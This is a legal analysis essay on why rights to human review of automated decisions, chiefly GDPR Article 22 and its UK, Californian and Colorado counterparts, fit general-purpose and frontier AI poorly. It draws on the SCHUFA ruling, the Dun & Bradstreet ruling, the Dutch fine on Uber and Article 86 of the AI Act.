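# Why rights to human review of automated decisions do not reach general-purpose and frontier AI

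## How a right to human review works

A right to human review lets a person ask a human to reconsider a decision that a computer system has made about them. For example, a scoring program might have rejected their loan application, or fraud-detection software might have locked them out of the ride-hailing platform they drive for. The person usually also has the right to give their view of the case and to contest the result. A decision counts as automated when an organisation reaches it by technical means without meaningful human involvement.

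*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the right to human review to a French data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision solely on automated processing if it involved assessing human behaviour. A European directive of 1995 widened the rule into a general right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, kept this right as Article 22, now the best-known review right.

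The rule developed around programs that each did one job, such as producing a credit score. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and makes it available. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank sorting loan applications. The affected person is anyone the output affects, including people who have never used the system.

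An AI agent is a system, built on a model, that plans a series of actions and carries them out using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with limited human direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. For example, the model produces text, the agent chooses what to do with it, and the agent then makes a payment. Any of these can go wrong without the others.

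The EU also has a law specifically for AI, the AI Act of 2024. The Council of the EU adopted its latest amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Most of the Act's duties concern how organisations build and use AI systems, though Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The GDPR is still the place to start for a right to human review.

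### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's characteristics, such as their creditworthiness or reliability. The controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data, must comply.

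The right therefore applies only when three conditions are met. The first is that there is a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. In the simplest case, a lender refuses anyone who scores below a threshold, such as 600. The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted the term more broadly, holding in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

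The main limit on Article 22 is the word "solely", which excludes tools that advise an official who then makes the decision. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies, as Rijo notes, when a company has an employee approve each score without scrutiny. It is less clear how much scrutiny is enough, and a company that wants to stay outside the article has an incentive to argue that a little is sufficient.

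The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority refuses a social benefit or a company cancels a contract. The GDPR does not define the looser phrase, "similarly significantly affects", but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. Most targeted advertising and most chatbot answers do not meet this standard.

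Article 22(2) contains three exceptions under which an organisation may take a solely automated decision. The first is for decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The second is for decisions authorised by EU or national law that also lays down suitable safeguards; the preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion. The third is for decisions made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, which can be used in an automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

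The right to human review is in Article 22(3) and applies to the exceptions to the first paragraph's restriction on automated decisions. People can therefore call in a human mainly where the law has allowed an automated decision. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where it relies on a statute, that statute sets the safeguards. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public only that safeguards "may include" human intervention.

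There is a long-running dispute over whether the first paragraph of Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. The wording ("shall have the right") favours the second reading, but the data protection authorities treated it as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, and practitioners now generally follow them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, treats the article as a general prohibition and connects it with human dignity, on the view that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. If Article 22 is a prohibition, a company breaks the law as soon as it takes the decision, even if nobody complains, whereas if it is a right to invoke, the company is safe until someone finds out and objects.

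People can find out about automated decisions through Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, which require controllers to disclose that they take such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that controllers must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. Three months later an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

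In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new version would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft left the change out, so member states seem to have had doubts too. Governments announced their common position on the package on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Article 22 remains as adopted until they and the European Parliament agree on a final text.

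### Five things the right needs in practice

The safeguards in Article 22(3) are short, and they take a good deal for granted. For a request for human review to achieve anything, five things have to be in place:

1. A decision about an identified person. At some point a system, or the organisation running it, must have settled something about someone: refused the loan, closed the account, rejected the application. Without that there is no case file for a reviewer to open.
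2. Someone bound to answer. The law must oblige a particular organisation to receive the request and deal with it. Under the GDPR this is the controller.
3. A claimant. The affected person has to learn that the decision took place and that software took it, and must then care enough to object.
4. A capable reviewer. The human who looks again needs the information and the competence to judge the case, and the authority to change the result.
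5. A reversible outcome. If the reviewer agrees with the claimant, the organisation must be able to put things right, by granting the loan or reopening the account.

No statute lists these five conditions, but a right to human review has no practical effect unless all of them hold. When a lender refuses credit, all five usually hold without anyone having to think about them.

The argument is that review rights do not reach general-purpose and frontier AI because one or more of the five elements is often missing. A provider that releases a new model makes no decision about any particular member of the public. An agent that deletes the wrong database may harm people unknown to both its user and its provider. Some of the gravest concerns are about systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm to the public or society from the most capable general-purpose models. Such harm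 may affect everyone at once and leave nothing for a reviewer to reverse.

Human review is an after-the-fact, or "ex post", remedy. Like damages and fines, it follows a decision or a harm. A prior, or "ex ante", duty binds an organisation before any harm occurs, as when the law requires a provider to test a model before releasing it. If the five parts are missing in some class of cases, prior duties are the obvious alternative, although they have their own difficulties.

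When a bank uses a general-purpose model to refuse loans without human involvement, the refusal is still an automated decision, and the applicant has the same rights as if the bank had used an older scoring program. It is unclear how far the right to human review extends to the other things such models do.

### Versions in the UK, California and Colorado

Laws in other jurisdictions cover different sets of decisions. The most important comparison here is between their triggers, the conditions a decision must meet for the law to apply.

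The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. These apply to nearly the same decisions, those with legal or similarly significant effects taken without meaningful human involvement. However, organisations may now generally take such decisions on any ordinary legal basis, provided they offer safeguards. According to the law firm Bristows, the prohibition survives only for decisions that use special category data (sensitive data such as health records), but every significant automated decision must still allow for challenge and human review. The firm adds that this prohibition is wider than it looks, because job applicants and customer service callers often disclose health conditions or political opinions. For most decisions, though, a person in Britain must now rely on review afterwards,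 while a person in France can still argue that the company should not have automated the decision at all.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when a business makes a significant decision about someone, for example on lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, actually analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. This is close to the European idea of meaningful involvement, but California's rules spell out the tests. Unlike in Europe, the remedy is a right to opt out of the automated process, though a business can often offer an appeal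 to a human reviewer instead.

Colorado's law has the widest trigger. On 14 May 2026 the state's governor signed a law that repealed its AI Act of 2024 and replaced it with a narrower statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that a business uses to "materially influence a consequential decision", so it can apply even when a human takes the final decision. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the underlying definition includes predictions, rankings and scores that merely guide or assist a decision about an individual. If a recruiter reads a software ranking and then picks from the top of it, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, but Colorado's statute may well.

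The law gives people a right to human review only after an adverse outcome and, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, only as far as is commercially reasonable. The privacy advocacy group EPIC complains that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decision-making, and that people cannot sue companies under it because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

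The attorney general's office kept the January start date in its draft rules of October 2026 but promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

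The four laws differ on how much human involvement is enough and on whether automation is forbidden, allowed or optional. The similarity that matters for frontier AI is that all four are triggered by a decision about an individual, not by a model's capabilities or its release to the public.

### The Uber fine of August 2026

The largest recent test of Article 22 involved software simpler than a general-purpose model. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 on the ride-hailing company Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when customers rated the driver too low. If the low ratings persisted, it deactivated the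 account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice.

The case began when 171 drivers in France turned to a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained on their behalf to the French regulator, the CNIL. The association filed the complaint in 2020 and supplemented it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam, the GDPR made the Dutch authority responsible for the investigation, which started in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The same complaint had already led to two fines on other grounds: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

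The Dutch authority readily found that the deactivations met all three conditions. Blocking an account was a decision. It was based solely on automated processing, with what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention". Its effect was significant because a blocked driver can no longer take rides and earn money. The authority therefore found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22. It also found a breach of Article 13 because Uber had told drivers too little about the automated process. Even if Uber had been able to rely on its contracts with drivers, Article 22(3) would have required it to let them reach a human.

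All five parts of a working review were present or easy to provide. Each deactivation concerned one identifiable driver. Uber ran both the platform and the software, so it was clearly the responsible company. The drivers noticed at once that something had happened, because their work stopped. An ordinary employee could have checked the trips and ratings behind a fraud warning, judged whether the suspicion was justified, and reactivated the account if it was not. Uber could have provided a human reviewer but, according to the authority's findings, did not.

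Even so, the right worked slowly and only in part. Drivers needed an association to gather their complaints and two national regulators to pursue them; they did not win this by asking individually for a review. It helped greatly that Article 22 operates as a prohibition, which let the authority punish the practice as a whole. Many people would not get as far as complaining. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, cites April 2026 research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. Reversal was also incomplete, because reopening an account does not bring back the fares a driver missed, and an administrative fine goes to the state rather than to the driver.

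The size of the fine supports the right better than its timing does. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo calculates that this one was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the maximum and large enough to make other platforms examine their own account-blocking software. But it came eight years after the first incidents, about six after the complaint and about four after the conduct ended. Uber told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that its present system includes human reviews and lets drivers appeal. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

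## When a model's output counts as a decision

The first question about a general-purpose model is whether its output counts as a decision, because the model produces text and somebody else usually decides what to do with it. In the Uber case, nobody had to argue about whether blocking a driver's account was a decision.

The main authority on when a model's output counts as a decision is a case about credit scores, which are much simpler than the output of a general-purpose model. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had to determine whether a credit score is a decision about the person it describes, even though the agency that calculates it lends no money. Lawyers usually call the judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue.

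### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a credit agency, sells businesses information on how likely people are to pay what they owe. It calculates a person's score, which is a probability, by assigning her to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

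Most of the case depended on that last reply. If SCHUFA was right, it made no decisions, and neither Article 22 nor the duty to explain the logic of an automated decision applied to it. In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which paused the case and referred a question to the CJEU.

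The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating the probability that someone can repay a loan is "already" a solely automated decision with significant effects. It assumed that the agency passes the figure to a third party, which "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The CJEU adopted the Wiesbaden court's phrase "draws strongly" in its answer without defining it.

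The CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn. The first is that a decision exists. The court noted that the article's wording covers acts with significant effects as well as those with legal effects, and that under the preamble a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The court made this argument in three short paragraphs and gave no example of an act too slight to count.

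The judges spent even less time on the second condition, sole reliance on automated processing, because all sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. A loan officer at the bank might have looked at the score before refusing OQ, but the judges were examining the score rather than the refusal, and no human had helped calculate it. Before SCHUFA, a company could assume that the word "solely" excluded any tool whose output an employee read before deciding. Since then, the employee's involvement helps the company only if the employee does not simply follow the output.

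For the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore plays a determining role in whether credit is granted and affects the person significantly. This means the score's legal status depends on what banks do with it. If SCHUFA sent the same score to a lender that ignored scores, it would have no significant effect and would be hard to call a decision.

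The CJEU then considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal were the only decision. The agency would escape the restrictions in Article 22 even though its score had in practice settled the matter. OQ could not demand an explanation from the agency, because the agency would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how the agency reached the score. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another make the decision.

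The judgment also supports reading Article 22 as a prohibition. The CJEU called it "a prohibition in principle", which a company can infringe even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The only possible exception in OQ's case was a provision of German data protection law on the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but said that without a valid exception SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition.

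### What the controller must explain

Once an output counts as a decision, the person affected can ask how the controller reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the CJEU settled how much the controller must explain.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had explained too little. The agency gave no further information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had complied.

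CK went back to court, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should disclose the data it had processed about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

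The CJEU held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the GDPR, because an ordinary person would not find it concise or intelligible. However complex the system is, the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data went into the decision. The judges suggested that a national court might be satisfied if the agency told CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the "actual" profiling differed from the favourable result it had shown her, the agency would have to explain that too.

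The reason for this is in Article 22(3), which gives people the right to state their view and contest the decision. They cannot usefully do either if they do not understand why the controller decided against them. The CJEU therefore also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The word "actually" creates a difficulty for an organisation that assesses people with a general-purpose model. The organisation has the instruction it wrote, the documents it supplied and the text that came back. If it asks the model why an applicant was placed ninth, the reply will be newly generated text, not a record of how the ranking came about, and may be no more reliable than the statement about equal weighting. A better method, close to what the CJEU suggested, is to change one item in the application, run the ranking again and see whether the applicant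 moves. The test needs repeating, since such models can give different answers to the same input.

### Four outputs of one model

Neither judgment involved a model that generates text, but their reasoning can still be applied by analogy to the different outputs a single general-purpose model might produce.

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for one post and asks the model to rank them. A recruiter reads the top ten and rejects the other 190 unread. The ranking is profiling under the GDPR because it predicts how well each person would do the job, and no human takes part in producing it. Losing the chance of a job is a significant effect, and recruiting without human intervention is one of the two examples in the GDPR's preamble. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking is a decision, rather than only material for one, if the recruiter draws strongly on it. She drew on nothing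 else when she rejected the 190. For the ten she did read, the ranking may have been only a preliminary sorting, so the same list can contain decisions about some applicants and not about others.

Article 22 probably doesn't apply when a recruiter treats the ranking as one opinion among several and regularly invites lower-ranked candidates. It might apply when a recruiter simply picks from the top of the list, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

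In SCHUFA, the argument about a gap in protection depended on there being three parties, one of which held the explanation while another issued the refusal. Here, an employer that runs the model itself does both. A court could still reach the same result on more ordinary grounds, by finding that the recruiter's part was a formality and that the rejection itself was solely automated. If a recruitment platform ranked the candidates and sent employers a shortlist, the situation would be almost exactly parallel to SCHUFA.

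Proof would be harder than in OQ's case, where the Wiesbaden court had found that low scores nearly always led to refusals. An applicant sees only one rejection letter and would need the employer's records to show a pattern. Explaining the result would also be harder, because someone may have come eleventh only because of who else applied. If an explanation would reveal other people's data, the CJEU requires the controller to give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the claimant may see.

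Suppose someone asks the model about a named accountant and it replies, wrongly, that he has a conviction for fraud. The reply contains personal data, no human wrote it, and it could do him serious damage. But there is no decision, because nobody has refused the accountant anything and the person who asked may do nothing with the answer. The CJEU did say that a decision can include acts that affect a person "in many ways", and a false accusation can do that. However, OQ's score counted because lenders acted on scores, and here nobody has acted yet.

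If a company asks a chatbot about every prospective accountant and rejects one because of the reply, the reply has much the same role as SCHUFA's credit score. If no human looks into the matter, the rejection is itself an automated decision. The comparison is weaker when one person asks one question. Banks routinely received SCHUFA's scores and nearly always followed them, but a single conversation shows no such pattern.

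The accountant also has rights that do not depend on a decision. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and lets people have their data corrected or erased. These rights may well be more useful to him than Article 22, but they concern the data and do not oblige anyone to reconsider how he has been treated.

Article 22 protects people from decisions that others make about them, so it does not cover decisions that users make themselves on a model's advice. For example, a user asks a model whether to accept a redundancy package, follows its advice and signs. The advice is automated and concerns her, and the effect is legal because she has given up claims against her employer. But she made the decision herself, and a right to contest it would not help her, because no reviewer at the model's provider could withdraw her signature. This is true even if she drew strongly on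 the output, because the ruling in SCHUFA refers to reliance by a third party, and there is none between her and the model.

Advice is harder to classify when it comes from the organisation that decides the matter. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify, and she never applies. The office has not refused her, but she is as badly off as if it had. A court might treat the chatbot's answer as a measure that significantly affects her, especially if the office knows that most people who get this answer give up. It might equally hold that there is nothing to review until she makes a claim. SCHUFA does not settle the question, because OQ had applied for her loan and been refused.

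Computer code is the easiest of the four outputs to classify. When a developer asks for a function that sorts dates, the result is automated, but it isn't a decision and concerns nobody. The GDPR governs personal data, so it does not apply to the function.

Code written by a model can affect people later, for example when a lender uses it to score loan applicants. Each score can be a decision under SCHUFA, and the applicant can challenge it, but the program is only the rule that produces the scores. The CJEU made the same distinction when it applied Article 22 to the calculation of a value for a particular person, not to SCHUFA's formula. A mistake in the program might lower thousands of scores, but a review request could reach it only through an individual score. If the faulty code controls a machine instead of scoring applicants, there may be no individual score to challenge. If an agent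 runs the code it has written, its actions need separate analysis.

### Broad and narrow readings

On the day of the SCHUFA judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information published *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), which argued that the court's reasoning carries over to many AI systems. Its examples are software that sorts job applications in advance and software that identifies suitable patients for a medical study.

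The authority reasoned that if such software has developed its own criteria and people can barely understand them, a person who receives its results has little choice but to trust them, even though they look like suggestions. That person is in much the same position as a bank with a SCHUFA score. To stay outside Article 22, an organisation must therefore have a human assess each case. The reviewer needs expertise, enough time, and the ability to understand the logic behind a suggestion and override it if necessary.

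The Hamburg Commissioner's reading goes further than the CJEU's judgment. The CJEU judged the importance of a score by how banks used it, specifically the refusals that followed. The Commissioner added that people can be expected to follow an AI system's output because they cannot check it. That is often true, but a recruiter who cannot understand a ranking may also ignore it, so an output being hard to understand does not prove that people rely on it. A press release from one regional authority also does not bind a court. Both of its examples are assessments of individuals, so even this broad reading offers little support for treating a false statement, private advice or code as a decision.

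On a narrower reading, the text that a general-purpose model generates becomes a decision only through a particular use. The wording of the CJEU's ruling favours this reading, because it refers to a probability value that a credit agency calculates about someone's ability to pay and on which a third party draws strongly. A credit score has one main purpose, and SCHUFA knew what its customers wanted it for. A general-purpose model may rank applicants for one user and translate a recipe for the next, and its provider often does not know which outputs determine an outcome for someone.

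Under the narrow reading of generated text, an output can itself be the decision, but there must be evidence that somebody used it as one. This differs from the restrictive interpretation that the CJEU rejected, under which the score could only be a preparatory act, whatever the bank did with it.

Both the narrow reading and the Hamburg authority's reading require the output to play a decisive role, but they differ on how much a human must do to take that role away from it. A recruiter might spend five minutes on each application with the model's ranking beside her and agree with it nine times out of ten. On the narrow reading, a court would ask whether she had formed her own view, and the cases where she disagreed would count in the employer's favour. In Hamburg she would also have to understand why the model had ranked the applicants as it did. Few recruiters could meet that standard with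 a large language model, so almost any serious use of one to assess people would come under Article 22. The authority seems prepared to accept this. It wrote that its requirement is "fundamentally in conflict" with autonomous assessments by AI, and that only close human control of the system's training can satisfy it.

The narrow reading fits the two judgments better, because both rest on a known use of the score in refusing people contracts. But it makes disclosure difficult. Controllers must tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data, and if a ranking becomes a decision only when staff come to rely on it, the employer may not yet know that there is anything to disclose. Reliance can also grow gradually. If a recruiter checks every application in January but hardly any by June, the ranking's legal status changes without any change to the software.

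SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both concerned numerical credit scores, so they leave several questions open. The CJEU did not say how often a third party must follow an output before it "draws strongly" on that output, or whether once is enough. The court also did not have to consider whether a sentence about a person can be a decision in the way a score can, or whether its reasoning applies when the same organisation generates the output and acts on it.

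### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would not have settled these questions, because it covered when a solely automated decision is lawful but did not define "decision".

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's proposed wording. The Commission wanted to replace the right in the first paragraph with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only under the three existing exceptions. It would also have extended the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

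The change to the contract exception would probably have mattered more in practice. Suppose an online lender has enough staff to read every application but rejects one automatically. Today the applicant can argue that automation was convenient for the lender but not necessary for the contract, and if she is right, the refusal was unlawful from the start. The amendment would have removed that argument. She could still have asked for human review afterwards, because the Commission did not propose to rewrite Article 22(3), although that paragraph refers to exceptions in Article 22(2), which the new text would have merged into Article 22(1). The law would have relied more on review after the decision and less on limits to automation, as British law now does.

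The new opening words are harder to assess. "Only" would still have excluded every other case, so the Commission could fairly call the change a clarification. But the CJEU had found a prohibition in the existing wording, and new wording would have let companies contest that prohibition again.

National governments appeared to drop the change from their early compromise draft in the Council, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A paragraph in the preamble to a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to describe Article 22 as a right again, much as the GDPR does now. But the same paragraph keeps the Commission's point that, for contracts, a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it. If several automated methods would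 work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive one.

Judges use a law's preamble to interpret its articles, though the preamble cannot override them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU read "decision" broadly, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". A sentence about contracts in the new preamble could therefore weaken the rejected applicant's argument even if the wording of Article 22 stayed the same.

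The governments did not adopt the June draft. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech technology association, the item came off the Council's agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, in document ST 14756/26. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, highlights the decision to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and the new standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). The June draft is evidence of where the talks on Article 22 were heading by the summer, but not of the wording that governments approved in October.

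The European Parliament had no position at that point, and Rudl expected it to reach one in February 2027. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament to the parts of the package on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In March 2026, the EU's heads of state and government had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, but Parliament's timetable is too late for this one to meet that deadline.

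## Who has to answer a request for review

Under the GDPR, a job applicant who wants a human to reconsider her rejection must ask the controller, which is normally the employer. But an employer that uses AI has often bought its software from one company, which built it on another company's model, and usually neither company has to answer her request.

### From the employer to the model provider

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a bookkeeper. The employer uses recruitment software from a specialist vendor. The software sends her application to a general-purpose model, with an instruction the vendor wrote, and the model returns a score of 54 out of 100. The employer has set the software to reject anyone below 60, so the software emails her a refusal a few minutes later. She asks the employer for a human review.

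The employer can do the most for the applicant. It holds her application, her score and the requirements for the post, and it chose the cut-off. A recruiter can read the application, conclude that she is qualified and invite her to an interview. But the recruiter probably cannot tell her why she scored 54, because vendors tend to keep their instructions to the model confidential and the employer may not know which model the software uses.

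The vendor can disclose its instruction to the model and, if it kept them, the text it sent and the model's reply. It can also rewrite the instruction or switch to another model, which changes the scoring for all its customers. But it cannot offer her an interview, and it usually has no duty to reply to her. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data only on another organisation's instructions is a "processor". It must help that organisation, the "controller", deal with requests, but the controller must answer them.

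Although the provider knows the most about the model, it knows the least about the bookkeeper. If it runs the model on its own servers, it processed her application as one of millions of requests. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the vendor may run the model itself, in which case the provider never receives her application. The provider can disclose test results and known weaknesses. It can also retrain the model, but retraining changes the output for every other user too.

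Even the provider could not reliably say why she scored 54. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, points out that large language models are too complex for anyone to trace the path from input to output. The available methods for explaining an output are applied afterwards and only approximate the model's reasoning, and they become less reliable as models grow more complex.

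Suppose the model gives low scores to people who spent several years out of work caring for children. The review corrects the bookkeeper's refusal, but the next applicant with a similar gap gets a similar score, because reversing a refusal in the employer's records does not change the model. The recruiter may not notice the pattern, since she sees only one odd score. If she does report it, the vendor can tell the model to ignore such gaps. Other products built on the same model will keep the flaw until their vendors do the same or the provider fixes it, and Article 22 gives applicants no right to require the provider to fix it.

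When people take a complaint beyond the employer, the organisations they approach often deny responsibility. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 disputes between affected people and the organisations that develop, use or govern AI systems, and lists such denials among six common responses. It recommends that challengers map the supply chain early, which is sound advice for a union or a campaign group but a lot to ask of someone who has lost one chance of an interview.

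### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a separate right, but this too applies only against the organisation that used the system. Under Article 86, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, "any affected person" can obtain an explanation from a deployer that made a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights, but on this wording they do not have to prove the impact before asking.

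Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a recruiter considers the score of 54 and then writes the refusal herself, the bookkeeper can still ask for an explanation.

The right is narrow in other respects. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The listed uses include recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. EU or national law can create further exceptions. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so Article 86 matters mainly when a human took part.

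A general-purpose model is not on the list merely because someone could use it for recruitment. The employment entry covers systems "intended to be used" to recruit or select people. That wording describes the vendor's software well, but it is harder to apply when a recruiter pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot. In that situation, Article 25 of the Act treats an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as the provider of the resulting system, so the added responsibility falls on the employer, not on the company that made the model.

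The deployer must explain the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bookkeeper should therefore learn that software scored her application, what the recruiter did with the score, and which considerations led to the refusal. Some of this depends on information from the providers of the system and its underlying model. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, mentions continuing obligations for documentation passed between model providers, system providers and deployers. But such documents describe a system in general and cannot show what happened to one application.

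Article 86 requires the employer only to give an explanation. Although the article appears in a section of the Act headed "Remedies", it does not entitle the applicant to state her view, contest the refusal or have a human reconsider it. The explanation may still give her evidence for a discrimination claim, or for arguing that the recruiter's involvement was a formality and so Article 22 does apply.

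It should be clearer when she can start using this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, changed the AI Act's timetable because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it.

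The right formally exists already, but Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. An employer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not cover any yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already published. Unless a court agrees with her, she can count on the right only from 2 December 2027.

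### The same refusal from many employers

The bookkeeper has so far applied for one job, but most people apply for several, and the employers may all use products built on the same model. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021 and describes one consequence, "outcome homogenization", in which certain people get bad results from many systems.

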